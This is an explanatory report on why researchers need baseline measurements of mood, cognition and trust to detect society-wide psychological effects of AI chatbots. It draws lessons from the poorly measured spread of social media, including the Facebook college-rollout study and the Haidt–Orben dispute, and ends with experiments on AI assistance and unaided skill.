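# Collecting baseline data to detect society-wide psychological effects of AI

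## What a baseline is, and which baselines can still be collected

Baseline data are records of people's mood, reasoning, trust and AI use from before chatbots and related products reached them, or from as early in the products' spread as possible. Researchers need these records to tell whether the products change how people across a society think, feel and trust one another. Psychologists and public health experts called for long-term records of this kind in 2025 and 2026, when hundreds of millions of people already used the products.

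Suppose that in 2030 the average score on the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, is half a point higher in a national health survey than it was in 2026. AI use has grown over the same period, but rents may also have risen, people may have become more willing to admit to low mood, and the survey office may have replaced its interviewers with a web form. Some commentators will blame chatbots, and others will answer that chatbots comfort people who have nobody else to talk to. If the survey did not record who used AI and how much, neither side can show that the other is wrong, and the missing data can't be recovered later. Researchers in 2030 can ask people how they felt in 2026, but people remember past moods poorly, and their current mood affects what they remember.

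The vocabulary for this work is small, and the 2030 case supplies an example of each term.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Measurements from before an exposure begins or spreads | PHQ-9 scores from 2021 |
| Exposure | The thing whose effect researchers study, here some defined kind and amount of AI use | An hour or more a day with a companion chatbot |
| Outcome | What may change as a result | The PHQ-9 score |
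| Cohort or panel study | A study that measures the same people repeatedly over months or years | 5,000 people who fill in the PHQ-9 every spring from 2026 to 2030 |
| Repeated cross-section | A survey that asks the same questions of a fresh sample each time | A survey that finds 5,000 new people every spring |
| Probability sample | A sample in which every member of the population had a known chance of selection | Households picked at random from a national address list |
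| Standard deviation (SD) | The typical spread of scores between people, used as the unit for the size of an effect | If scores typically spread by 5 points, a half-point rise is 0.1 SD |

A panel can show that a particular person's score rose after that person started using a chatbot. But panels lose participants between waves, and this attrition is especially damaging if depressed people leave sooner than others. A repeated cross-section avoids attrition by surveying a new sample each time, but a rise in its average does not show which people changed.

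Much of the best-known evidence on AI and mental crisis comes from personal accounts and chat logs, not from a probability sample. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation that has gathered almost 450 accounts of delusional spirals linked to chatbots, and two studies of nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people. Chat logs let researchers follow how a delusion grows in conversation. They can't be used to estimate how common such delusions are, because people chose to send them in and nobody knows how many other users the 450 represent. A chat log also starts when the person starts using the chatbot, so by itself it includes no data from before that use.

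### Three questions that need different data

People who ask how AI affects human psychology may mean any of three questions, and data that would answer one can be useless for another.

Researchers may want to know whether AI use changes the person who uses it. For that, they need to measure the same people before and after they start using AI, record each person's use, and take the same measurements from similar people who did not start. If a woman's PHQ-9 score goes from 4 to 7 in the year she takes up a companion chatbot, the 4 is her baseline, and the change among comparable non-users suggests how much of the rise would have happened anyway. Experiments that assign people to use a chatbot or go without can also answer this question, but only over the weeks or months the experiment lasts.

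Researchers may instead be asking about a whole population, including non-users. Comparing users with non-users can then mislead badly because of spillover, the effect of some people's AI use on people who do not use it. Suppose AI use raises loneliness by 0.2 SD among users and, because users have less time for their friends, by 0.1 SD among everyone else. A survey that compares the two groups finds a gap of 0.1 SD, half the true effect on users. If half the population uses AI, average loneliness has risen by 0.15 SD (half of 0.2 plus half of 0.1), but the comparison misses the 0.1 SD increase that both groups share. To detect that increase, researchers need to know the population's average before AI use spread. This requires repeated cross-sections of probability samples, preferably in regions that took up AI at different times.

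Effects may also build up over years. A change of 0.02 SD a year would be too small for almost any one-year study to detect, but it would add up to 0.2 SD in a decade. Only a long panel that records each person's history of use as well as the outcome can track such a change. Even then, "five years of use" is hard to interpret, because somebody who began in 2023 has used a series of quite different systems under the same brand name.

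### How far adoption has gone

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and about 700 million by July 2025, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users, a "collective" figure that may include products other than ChatGPT.

TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey that found 49% of US adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. Another survey, which Mills Rodrigo cites, found that 52% of Americans use them every week. The weekly figure should be the lower of the two, since it excludes occasional users. Differences in sampling and wording probably explain the discrepancy, but it suggests that people's AI use will be hard to reconstruct later from whatever polls happen to exist.

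People can also encounter AI without opening a chatbot. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) reports that 60% of US adults read AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries that Google places above its search results. Since 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of US adults read these summaries without using a chatbot. A study that classified people by chatbot use alone would count them as unexposed.

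Many adults in rich countries already use AI, so researchers can no longer collect a baseline from before they started. If a panel recruits American adults in 2027 and treats its first wave as the baseline, about half of them will already be using AI, some for more than four years. Later waves can still detect much of any effect that builds slowly. But if an effect appears in the first few months of use and then levels off, the first wave will already include it, later waves will show no further change, and the researchers may wrongly report that AI had no effect.

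People recruited late have also had time to form opinions about AI. In *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, McClain (2026) found that young adults were the most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for them personally. People who expect harm may report more of it, so a late baseline should record expectations as well as mood.

### Which baselines remain

The cleanest baselines already exist. Long-running surveys and cohort studies hold scores for depression, loneliness, trust and school achievement from years before November 2022, and nothing that happens now can affect those scores. If a study can still contact its participants, researchers can repeat the old questions and add new ones about AI. But the baseline covers only what was asked at the time. Many people answered questions about low mood in 2019, but few surveys recorded how often people checked a doubtful claim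 for themselves or wrote a difficult letter without help. The pandemic also affected scores from 2020 and 2021, so a single wave from those years is a bad reference point, and researchers will want several earlier waves to establish the trend.

Researchers can still collect a baseline from children who have not started using AI, at least for now. Prinstein (2025), a psychologist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that over half of young people use chatbots at least a few times a month. He has since surveyed more than 2,000 middle schoolers in one US state and found that more than half use chatbots, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026). Recruiting at 12 is therefore too late for many children. A study would have to begin in primary school, or earlier where toddlers have AI-enabled toys. These first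 measurements would not be enough on their own, because children change so much as they grow, with or without chatbots. A child reasons better at 12 than at 8, for example, so researchers also need scores from children who reached the same ages before 2022.

Researchers can still collect baselines in places and groups that use AI little. About half of US adults do not use chatbots, and the share is presumably much higher in countries where few people have access. Non-users may differ from users in age, income or outlook, and these differences can be mistaken for effects of AI. Measuring the same region before and after adoption helps with this problem. If researchers measure a low-use region in 2027 and adoption takes off there in 2029, they can check whether outcomes changed when adoption rose, and whether they also changed at that time in regions where AI was already in use.

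Baselines can also still be collected for specific uses of AI, and for AI products, that have yet to spread. In a panel of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, which Mills Rodrigo cites, 13.1% had consulted generative AI for mental health advice, as had 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21. Most young people could therefore still give a baseline for that use, even if they already used chatbots for other things, such as homework. The Center for Humane Technology, a US campaign group, expects the next generation of products to be persistent and proactive, talking in people's ears, managing their schedules and drafting their messages. Nearly everyone can still give a baseline for a product like that. Many of them already use chatbots, so if their current chatbot use is also recorded, the baseline will show what the new product adds for people who already use AI. This may be the easiest baseline to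 collect, but it can only be collected before such products spread, and OpenAI announced agents that can take on ongoing responsibilities in September 2026.

### Who is asking for the data

On 29 January 2026, the Delft Digital Ethics Centre, a World Health Organization (WHO) collaborating centre at Delft University of Technology, organised an online workshop with WHO support for more than 30 specialists in AI, mental health, ethics and policy. WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) makes one recommendation relevant to baselines, which is to include mental health in the impact assessment and monitoring of AI systems, including long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence. Its other two recommendations are to treat generative AI use as a public mental health concern, whether or not the product was meant for mental health, and to design support tools with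 clinicians and the people who will use them.

*Towards Responsible AI for Mental Health & Well-being* (2026), from Mondai, an AI centre on the Delft campus, is more specific. It divides the monitoring into determinants of health such as social connectedness, short-term measures such as depressive symptoms, and long-term measures such as dependence on the AI. In it, Claudi Bockting, a clinical psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, called for independent funding to test chatbots' effects worldwide. The recommendations don't specify which questionnaires to use or whom to sample, and Caroline Figueroa of Delft said that the field still urgently needs agreement on how to measure whether these tools harm or help young people. Such monitoring yields a baseline only if it starts before people begin using the product, but the recommendation covers systems already in use.

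The second call is American. In February 2026 Fairplay (2026), which campaigns against marketing to children, announced the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, with Zak Stein as its founder. The coalition has since dropped "Harms" from its name, although the headline of the AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) ends with the words "to Address AI's Psychological Harms". The release concerns its first conference, on 19 and 20 October 2026 at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. The organisers had expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities, SmarterArticles reports, and the participants agreed on seven areas of urgent research:

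- mental illness, including crises and deaths
- cognitive functioning, including learning
- social functioning, including attachment and relationships
- processes within the person, such as emotion regulation and identity
- overreliance and dependency
- epistemology and information, that is, how people come to know and believe things
- human development, especially in children and adolescents

They also agreed on a plan that includes shared research infrastructure, coordination with civil society and industry, and a literature review that the coalition will keep updating. Shared infrastructure could be very useful for building a baseline, because results from separate teams can be combined only if the teams ask the same questions in the same way.

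Several of the coalition's backers are campaign groups. Fairplay lobbies for laws on children and AI, the Center for Humane Technology became known for its warnings about social media, and the coalition's own literature review describes the project as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy". That doesn't make the seven areas a bad list, and most of them could show a benefit as easily as a harm. The Center for Humane Technology acknowledges that AI can reduce symptoms of depression and support learning. The slant is clearer in a questionnaire that Fairplay advertised at the launch, which asks adults to describe significant changes in behaviour, mood or relationships after prolonged use of AI. The replies can suggest what to measure, but people who noticed no change have little reason to respond, and a baseline has to include them.

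Prinstein (2025), who also backs the coalition, makes the most specific request. In *Questions for the Record for Mitch Prinstein*, his written answers to senators on behalf of the American Psychological Association, he gave the highest priority to studies that follow diverse groups of children into adulthood and record social competence, relationships, anxiety, depression and loneliness. A child who joined such a study at age 12 in 2027 would turn 25 in 2040. He also asked for a way to link people's AI records, with their full consent, to their survey answers or health records. The Center for Humane Technology likewise wants researchers to track emotions, behaviour and AI use over time. It says few do so because the work takes money, time and expertise, so evaluators instead test the chatbot's behaviour and infer the effect on people.

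Neither Prinstein nor the center wants lawmakers to wait 13 years before acting. Prinstein testified that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act", and several US states have acted. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since the start of 2026, requires that young users be told every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Mills Rodrigo notes that nobody has tested whether such disclosures work. Testing them also requires baseline data from before each law takes effect.

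## What was not measured when social media spread

Psychologists have argued for about a decade over whether social media made young people more depressed. They still disagree partly because hardly anyone recorded teenagers' social media use alongside their mental health as the platforms spread.

Facebook opened at Harvard University in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006. The Pew Research Center began counting social media users in 2005, when they made up 5% of US adults, and by 2019 the share had reached 72%, according to Scientific American's *Social Media Has Not Destroyed a Generation*. But to connect social media use with depression, researchers need data on both from the same people, and the organisers of the big youth surveys were slower to add a question about social media use.

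### When the youth surveys added the question

Much of the later argument about social media draws on three surveys. The University of Michigan has run Monitoring the Future among US eighth and tenth graders every year since 1991. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run the Youth Risk Behavior Survey in high schools every two years, also since 1991. Understanding Society, a panel study at the University of Essex, has followed about 40,000 UK households since 2009 and includes a questionnaire for children aged 10 to 15.

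| Survey | Running since | First question on social media use | Spread of social media by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the Future | 1991 | About 2009 | Facebook open to everyone for about three years |
| Understanding Society | 2009 | 2009 | Facebook open to everyone for about three years |
| Youth Risk Behavior Survey | 1991 | 2023 | About 95% of high-school-age teenagers on some platform |

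The date for Monitoring the Future is an estimate based on the number of answers. *There Is No Evidence That Associations Between Adolescents’ Digital Technology Engagement* (Vuorre, Orben and Przybylski, 2021) analysed 380,924 pupils' answers about depression from the surveys up to 2017, but only 120,265 answers about visiting social networking sites, which is roughly what eight or nine annual rounds would produce.

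*Frequent Social Media Use and Experiences with Bullying Victimization* (Young, McCain and colleagues) describes CDC's 2023 survey as the first with a question on how often students use social media. Before that, CDC asked a single question covering video games, texting, YouTube, Instagram and anything else besides schoolwork that students did on a device. A boy who played on his Xbox for four hours a night and a girl who spent four hours on Instagram would have given the same answer.

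In 2023, 77.0% of US high school students used social media at least several times a day. They were more likely than other students to report persistent sadness or hopelessness, but Young and colleagues point out that a single survey can't show which came first. To keep enough people in each group, the researchers also had to combine students who never used social media with light users. If most of the harm or benefit comes from using social media at all, comparing frequent users with everyone else will miss much of it. CDC has decades of answers about teenagers' health from the same survey, but there is no way to tell which of those earlier teenagers used social media.

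CDC also switched the survey from paper booklets to tablets in 2023, according to its *Overview and Methods for the Youth Risk Behavior Surveillance System*. If students are more or less willing to admit sadness on a tablet than on paper, the switch will account for some of any change in reported sadness since the previous round.

The 2009 questions were much better than nothing, but they too came late. Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University who blames smartphones and social media for much of the decline in teenagers' mental health, plotted CDC figures for suicides among Americans aged 13 to 18. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Five Facts About Teen Mental Health and Screens*, she describes a slight fall or no clear change from 1999 to 2007, then a steady rise from about 2008. Monitoring the Future therefore has no record of who was using social media just before the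 rise began. Researchers cannot use it to check whether the teenagers who joined early were already becoming more depressed than their classmates.

Starting late also leaves researchers with fewer years of data. Vuorre and colleagues had up to 26 years of data on television viewing, but some of their social media data covered only nine. The correlation between television viewing and mental health problems barely changed for a long time at first. They warn that social media may be in a similar early period, and that it may be too soon to conclude firmly whether it is becoming more or less harmful.

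### Outcome records that changed for other reasons

Hospitals recorded self-harm and suicidal thoughts long before Facebook, but these records are an imperfect baseline because the number of recorded cases depends partly on how often clinicians ask and what they write down. Corredor-Waldron and Currie (2023), in *To What Extent are Trends in Teen Mental Health Driven by Changes*, studied this using every hospital visit in New Jersey from 2008 to 2019. Suicide-related visits by young people rose over that period, with two sudden increases.

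The first increase, in 2012, came after the US Department of Health and Human Services encouraged clinicians in 2011 to screen girls and women aged 12 and over for depression every year. The second and sharper increase, in 2016 and 2017, followed a change in the rules for coding diagnoses. North Carolina State University's *Study Sheds Light on Increased Reports of Suicidal Behavior in Teens* explains that a doctor who saw a depressed patient with suicidal thoughts would previously have probably entered only the code for depression. From late 2016, the doctor had to enter codes for both. Recorded suicidal thoughts rose sharply, while self-harm, suicide attempts and deaths by suicide stayed essentially flat over the whole period.

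The 2011 advice is a particular problem for research on social media because it applied to girls and arrived as smartphones were becoming common. If Instagram was making girls suicidal, that would have led to a rise in recorded distress among girls from about 2012, but recorded distress would have risen then even if Instagram had no effect. Corredor-Waldron and Currie could separate the two explanations because they knew when the advice and the codes had changed and could look at suicidal thoughts and self-harm separately, which the total number of visits alone would not have allowed.

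This doesn't mean that the whole youth mental health crisis is an artefact of record-keeping. Corredor-Waldron believes the crisis is real, and her data come from one state. Twenge's national figures show that deaths rose too, which screening advice can't explain. Surveys of the public also show a steep rise. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) cites one in which the number of Americans aged 18 to 23 reporting a major depressive episode in the past year grew by 83% between 2008 and 2018. Hospital codes don't affect that figure, although a greater willingness to admit to depression might.

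### The dispute over small correlations

Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, argues in his book *The Anxious Generation* that heavy social media use causes anxiety and depression in adolescents, especially girls, and that this helps explain why both rose suddenly in several Western countries in the early 2010s. Twenge had made a similar case in 2017, noting that depression rose among people born between 1995 and 2012 as smartphones spread. She acknowledges that the link is correlational but calls her conclusion "a logical sequence of events".

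This argument's main strength is that it addresses the size and timing of the rise, which any rival explanation must also account for. American screening advice can't easily explain a rise in several countries at once. But many other things changed in the same years, and a correlation between two trends can't show which of those changes mattered.

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, then both at the University of Oxford, instead studied individual teenagers, using three data sets that covered more than 350,000 adolescents in the US and Europe. Technology use and well-being could be defined in so many defensible ways that the same data could have yielded roughly 10,000 papers reporting a negative association, 5,000 reporting none and 4,000 reporting a positive one. They therefore examined the whole range of possible analyses together, a method called specification curve analysis. Technology use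 accounted for 0.4% of the variation in well-being, about as much as eating potatoes did.

A share of 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, so a teenager whose use was 1 SD above average would, on average, have well-being about 0.06 SD lower. Orben, Przybylski and Tobias Dienlin then followed adolescents over time and found that a year's change in social media use predicted about 0.25% of the variation in how their life satisfaction changed.

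Twenge objects that percentages of variation explained always come out small and can hide effects that matter in practice. Figures from Vuorre, Orben and Przybylski illustrate her point. The probability of reporting a suicide plan was 9% among boys with average use of digital devices and 11% among boys one standard deviation above average. They call this difference small, but it is also an increase of about a fifth, and in a group of a million boys it would mean 20,000 more reporting a suicide plan. That matters for policy only if the devices are the cause, which a correlation can't show.

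Averaging can also hide opposite effects. Jeff Hancock, a psychologist at Stanford University, and his team pooled 226 papers with data on more than 275,000 people and found an overall association between social media use and well-being of 0.01, which is close to zero. That average combined losses with gains, because more use was associated with somewhat more depression (a correlation of 0.12) and anxiety (0.13), but also with stronger relationships (0.20). A baseline that included only a general happiness score could miss all three associations.

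*Social Media and Adolescent Health* (National Academies, 2024) reviewed this literature for the US and concluded that it did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. The report also explained why the evidence was so thin, so its conclusion does not clear the platforms, though it is sometimes quoted as if it did. To show that social media causes depression, a study must at least establish that the use came first, and few studies could do this because so many adolescents already used social media. Even fewer had followed people for long.

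Correlations between individuals also could not have settled Haidt's claim about whole populations, because one person's social media use can affect other people. A girl with no Instagram account may still be left out if her friends make all their plans there. Vuorre and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis could miss this kind of effect.

### Which came first

Candice Odgers, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, thinks causation runs mostly in the opposite direction from the one Haidt proposes. She argues that young people who already have mental health problems use the platforms more, or use them differently. Panel studies are supposed to detect this kind of reverse causation, and both sides cite them. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, an article on Haidt's website After Babel, reviews six such studies.

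One study that Odgers relies on, by Heffer and colleagues (2019), followed 597 Canadian pupils for a year. It reported that depression predicted later social media use among girls, while use did not predict later depression in either sex. But for boys the estimate from use to later depression was 0.145, slightly larger than the 0.131 from depression to later use that counted as a finding for girls. The boys' estimate missed statistical significance only because its confidence interval began at exactly zero. With so few pupils, the two directions could hardly be distinguished. A larger US study by Riehm and colleagues (2019) followed 6,595 adolescents and adjusted for their earlier mental health. Those who spent more than three hours a day on social media had a 60% higher risk of later anxiety and depression problems than those who spent none, although the confidence interval ran from 11%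 to 131%.

The strongest recent evidence for Haidt's side comes from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study, which began following more than 10,000 US children in 2015–16, when they were 9 or 10. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata et al., 2025) compared each child with that child's own average. Children who used social media more than usual tended to have more depressive symptoms a year later, with a coefficient of 0.07 from the first year to the second and 0.09 from the second to the third. Depressive symptoms did not predict later use. The children reported their own hours and their caregivers reported the symptoms, so a child's gloomy mood couldn't raise both answers.

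In 2025, Grund and Luciana used the same cohort and found that symptoms of anxiety and depression at about age 9 did not predict social media time at about 13. The After Babel article lists this study among those in which use predicted later depression. But by the article's description, Grund and Luciana tested only whether symptoms predicted use, so their result is evidence against Odgers's view but not direct evidence for Haidt's.

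Showing that social media use rose before depression doesn't prove that it caused the depression. The National Academies committee gives the example of a teenager who learns that their parents are divorcing and immediately turns to social media for distraction. The teenager may not become depressed until months later. In a panel study, the extra use would come first and seem to predict the depression.

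The two sides' numbers are also closer than their tone suggests. Orben and Przybylski's 0.4% and 0.25% correspond to correlations of roughly 0.06 and 0.05, and Nagata's coefficients are 0.07 and 0.09. The comparison is loose because the outcomes and methods differ. But Orben called the effects in this literature "tiny", while After Babel, using a guideline designed for models like Nagata's, calls 0.07 to 0.09 medium-sized. Much of the dispute is about how large an effect has to be to warrant concern.

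SCAMP, a British cohort study, shows that researchers could still get a useful baseline from children after the platforms had spread. According to *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* (2026), its participants were 11 at the first measurement, and the typical child spent about 20 minutes a day on social networking sites. Two years later, the typical child spent over an hour. The children who left the study had reported more use at the start than those who stayed, so the analysis is less informative about heavy users, the children who worry people most.

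### A baseline that existed by accident

The most persuasive study of social media's early effects, by Braghieri and colleagues, uses survey data collected for other purposes. Facebook's founders opened it to US colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006, and students needed an email address from a listed college to join. The American College Health Association was already running the National College Health Assessment, a survey that included questions on depression, anxiety and eating disorders. In Tech Policy Press' *A Causal Link Between Facebook and Mental Health*, Makarin says the survey covered more than 350 colleges. Its questions stayed the same from spring 2000 to spring 2008, so the study could use 17 waves and more than 430,000 responses from before, during and after Facebook's arrival.

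Braghieri and colleagues still needed to know when each college had joined Facebook. Earlier researchers had published dates for the first 100. For another 675, Braghieri's team used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Facebook's front page used to list the latest colleges to gain access, and the archive had saved that page every day and a half on average. In autumn 2005 Facebook moved the list to a page that the archive saved too rarely to be useful, so the record of dates ends there. To protect the colleges' privacy, the health association itself matched the dates to its survey and gave the researchers only the semester in which each college joined.

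The method, difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. Suppose that average distress at colleges with new access to Facebook rises from 0.10 to 0.20 SD over a year, and that at colleges still waiting it rises from 0.00 to 0.02. The early colleges were worse off to begin with, but that drops out, because only the changes of 0.10 and 0.02 enter the comparison. The estimated effect is the difference between them, 0.08 SD. With many colleges and many waves, the same idea becomes an equation:

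*distress = college + survey wave + β × Facebook + student characteristics + error*

The college term absorbs lasting differences between colleges, and the wave term absorbs anything that affected all students at the same time, such as a recession. Facebook is 1 if the student's college had access at the time of the survey and 0 if not, and β is the effect of that access. The estimate depends on the assumption that, without Facebook, average distress would have changed by the same amount at early and late colleges. Economists call this assumption parallel trends.

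Braghieri and colleagues estimated that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.15. To express this as a change in depression rates, they gave more than 500 present-day students both the old survey questions and the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.66. Using this relationship, they estimated that Facebook's arrival raised the share of students with depression by about 2 percentage points, from 25%. The effect on mental health was about 22% as large as the effect other researchers have found for losing a job.

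The health survey didn't ask about social media, so Braghieri and colleagues could not tell which students had a Facebook account, though about 85% of students at colleges with access had one by September 2005. Their estimate therefore covers everyone on campus, including students who never joined but whose friends had. Although it can't isolate the effect on users, it is better suited to studying a whole population because it includes the effects of other students' use. Experiments that pay scattered individuals to give up Facebook can't capture those effects, because the participants' friends keep using it.

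The main doubt is whether mental health at different colleges would have followed parallel trends without Facebook. Facebook started at Harvard, spread to other elite universities and reached many community colleges last. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, points out that students at the first colleges already had worse mental health than those at the last, and that the gap was about as large as the estimated effect of Facebook. Groups that start at different levels may not change by the same amount. If 20% of students at the first colleges and 10% at the last were in distress, and a bad year raised both rates by half, distress would rise by 10 percentage points at the first colleges and 5 at the last. The method would attribute the extra 5 points to Facebook.

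Eckles also shows that the result depends on the first and last colleges to get Facebook. Without the first colleges, the estimate falls from 0.085 to 0.059 SD and is no longer statistically significant, though he acknowledges that this drop could be due to chance. The estimate also loses significance without the last colleges. Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first colleges would tend to understate the average effect, since their students were at higher risk and had Facebook for longest. They had also checked the semesters before Facebook arrived and found no sign that early and late colleges were diverging, though Eckles considers those estimates too imprecise to rule this out. He still regards the general approach as more promising than most of the literature. On balance, the study makes it more likely than not that early Facebook had a harmful effect on students,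 but the size of that effect remains very uncertain.

Braghieri and colleagues also calculated that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. That figure deserves much less trust. It assumes that the effect stayed constant for 15 years, although their own results suggest that it built up with longer use. The health association also reworded its depression question in 2008, and the answers shifted with it, so Braghieri and colleagues had to estimate the size of the shift statistically. If the association had given both versions to a sample of students that year, researchers could have measured the shift directly.

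Nobody can run the same study on social media now. According to American Friends of Tel Aviv University's *TAU study finds evidence of Facebook’s negative impact on mental health*, billions of people use many different networks, so no comparable colleges are still waiting for access.

### What AI researchers could do differently

Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025), in *From social media to artificial intelligence*, expect many studies on AI and children, and they want researchers to avoid repeating the failings of social media research. They looked for limitations that recur across recent reviews of technology and young people's mental health, and they argue that addressing these in advance is the most effective way to build reliable evidence on AI. They ask researchers to interpret each new result within a shared framework and to build up conclusions gradually. They also stress that young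 people both shape technologies and are shaped by them, which is a reason to design studies that can detect reverse causation from the start.

Vuorre and Przybylski co-wrote the article, which refers to "the misunderstanding of social media harms", a phrase that Haidt would presumably not accept. But the advice is sound whichever side is right, because both have had to work with the same poor data. About 80% of the studies on social media measured people only once, according to Scientific American. Most relied on people's own estimates of their use, which are notoriously inaccurate, and nearly all measured how much people used social media but not what they did there. Only 24 of the 226 papers that Hancock pooled followed people over time.

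AI researchers could easily repeat the last of these mistakes. A survey that asked only "How often do you use AI?" would group a pupil who checks algebra homework with one who talks to a companion chatbot until two in the morning, much as CDC's old question grouped Xbox with Instagram. Somebody should also take the cheap precaution of keeping a public list of when each AI product became available in each country, school system or workplace. In the Facebook study, Braghieri and colleagues could reconstruct Facebook's rollout dates only because an archive happened to save the right page.

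### Whether the findings expire

Kevin Munger, who has written a book about YouTube, doubts that better data would have settled what effects social media had. In *Does Social Media Cause Anything?* (2024), he argues that social media isn't one thing whose effect researchers can estimate, and that it changes before they finish measuring it. He thinks a conclusive answer is impossible. He'd rather people first decide what kind of society they want, and then ask which technologies would help create it.

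Social media products can change before research on their effects is published. The Facebook that reached colleges in 2004 had profiles and friend lists but no feed of posts and no general photo sharing, so Braghieri and colleagues measured the effect of a product that no longer exists. Nagata and colleagues published in 2025 on children whose enrollment in the study had begun in 2015. The problem is worse for chatbots because companies can replace the underlying model between two waves of an annual survey.

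Researchers can check how fast findings go out of date, though. Vuorre and colleagues tracked eight associations between technology use and mental health problems, using data from 430,561 adolescents. Social media's association with emotional problems grew over the years, while the associations of social media and television with depression shrank. They detected no change in the other five. Even the clearest changes were smaller than 0.01 SD a year, which the researchers describe as a slow drift.

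At that rate a result would hold up reasonably well for two or three years. Over ten years, however, a drift of nearly 0.01 a year would add up to nearly 0.1, which is large when the strongest associations in 2017 were only about 0.15, so researchers would need to recheck old estimates. The effect could also change while the correlation stayed steady, since a platform could become more harmful while its most vulnerable users left. The one comparison of causal estimates is mildly reassuring. Braghieri and colleagues estimated the effect of Facebook's arrival on severe depression at 0.07 SD. In an experiment published in 2020, Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave a much later version of Facebook for a month and found an effect of 0.09 SD for a similar question. The studies differ in so many ways that the match may be a coincidence.

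Munger's objection applies much more strongly to a single estimate, such as 0.085 SD for "social media", than to the records from which researchers calculate it. The health association fixed its questions in 2000, before Facebook existed. Two decades later, Braghieri and colleagues could use the answers to study Facebook because the questions had stayed the same for eight years and the dates of access to Facebook had survived. They could also translate the old answers into PHQ-9 terms by giving both sets of questions to new students.

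Survey questions about technology use go out of date much faster than questions about mood. Monitoring the Future asked pupils how often they visited "social networking websites", with Facebook as the example, a description that fits TikTok poorly. Understanding Society's *Hours using social media on weekdays* still has a label about seeing friends through social websites, but the question for 16- to 21-year-olds now also covers gaming websites and apps. Reported hours might therefore rise because gamers are counting time they previously had no reason to include. If researchers record which product a person used and in which months, they can regroup the answers later. For example, they could compare people who used a chatbot before and after its maker added long-term memory, even if nobody thought that feature was important when the survey began.

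## Choosing what to measure in cognition, trust and mental health

A survey has room for perhaps a few dozen questions about how people think and feel, so researchers looking for effects of AI must leave out most possible outcomes. An outcome is worth including if it meets four conditions. First, researchers should already have several measurements of it from before late 2022. Second, the wording, the scoring and the way people take the test should have stayed the same. Third, AI use should have a plausible way to change the outcome, for better or worse. Fourth, the score must change when people do, which it may not if a question allows only two answers or nearly everyone already scores near the bottom of the scale.

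Few outcomes have all four. The measures with the longest history predate chatbots and weren't designed to detect their effects, and the measures that fit chatbots best have no earlier data for comparison. The best compromise is usually to keep an old question for its trend and add a new one alongside it.

### Abilities that may change

The best recent evidence on which abilities to watch comes from short experiments. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with US adults recruited online. In the first two, all participants worked through a series of fraction problems. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions, until the researchers removed it without warning for the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, and the researchers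 used skipping to measure persistence.

In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of the final problems and the control group 74%. Much of that gap may be an artefact of who was excluded. The researchers had dropped people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but anyone with GPT-5 could solve that many without understanding fractions. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the researchers were comparing roughly the better three-quarters of the control group with nearly all of the AI group.

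The second experiment fixed this by screening everyone on three easy problems before the AI appeared. Among the 585 people who remained, the AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, a difference of 0.20 SD. The AI group also skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could easily be chance. In the third experiment, which tested reading comprehension on 168 people after screening, those who had lost the AI answered 76% of questions correctly, against 89% in the control group, and skipped 8%, against 1%. The evidence for worse unaided performance is therefore stronger than the evidence for reduced persistence, although the paper's title lists persistence first.

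Liu and colleagues also found that the damage was concentrated among people who said they had used the AI to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People who ignored the AI altogether solved 89%, well above the control group, who had no AI either. These groups must therefore have differed in some way other than AI use that the three-question pretest was too crude to detect, so the results don't show that asking for hints is safe.

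Skill learning is the third candidate. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the AI users scored 17% lower (0.74 SD) on a later quiz taken without AI and did not finish the task significantly faster.

Other trials suggest the opposite. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised the unaided test scores of 211 participants by 0.27 SD, and most of the gain remained a week later. The effect seems to depend heavily on the assistant's design. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high school pupils, those who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 later did 17% worse in an exam without it, while those whose version gave hints instead of solutions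 showed no detectable loss.

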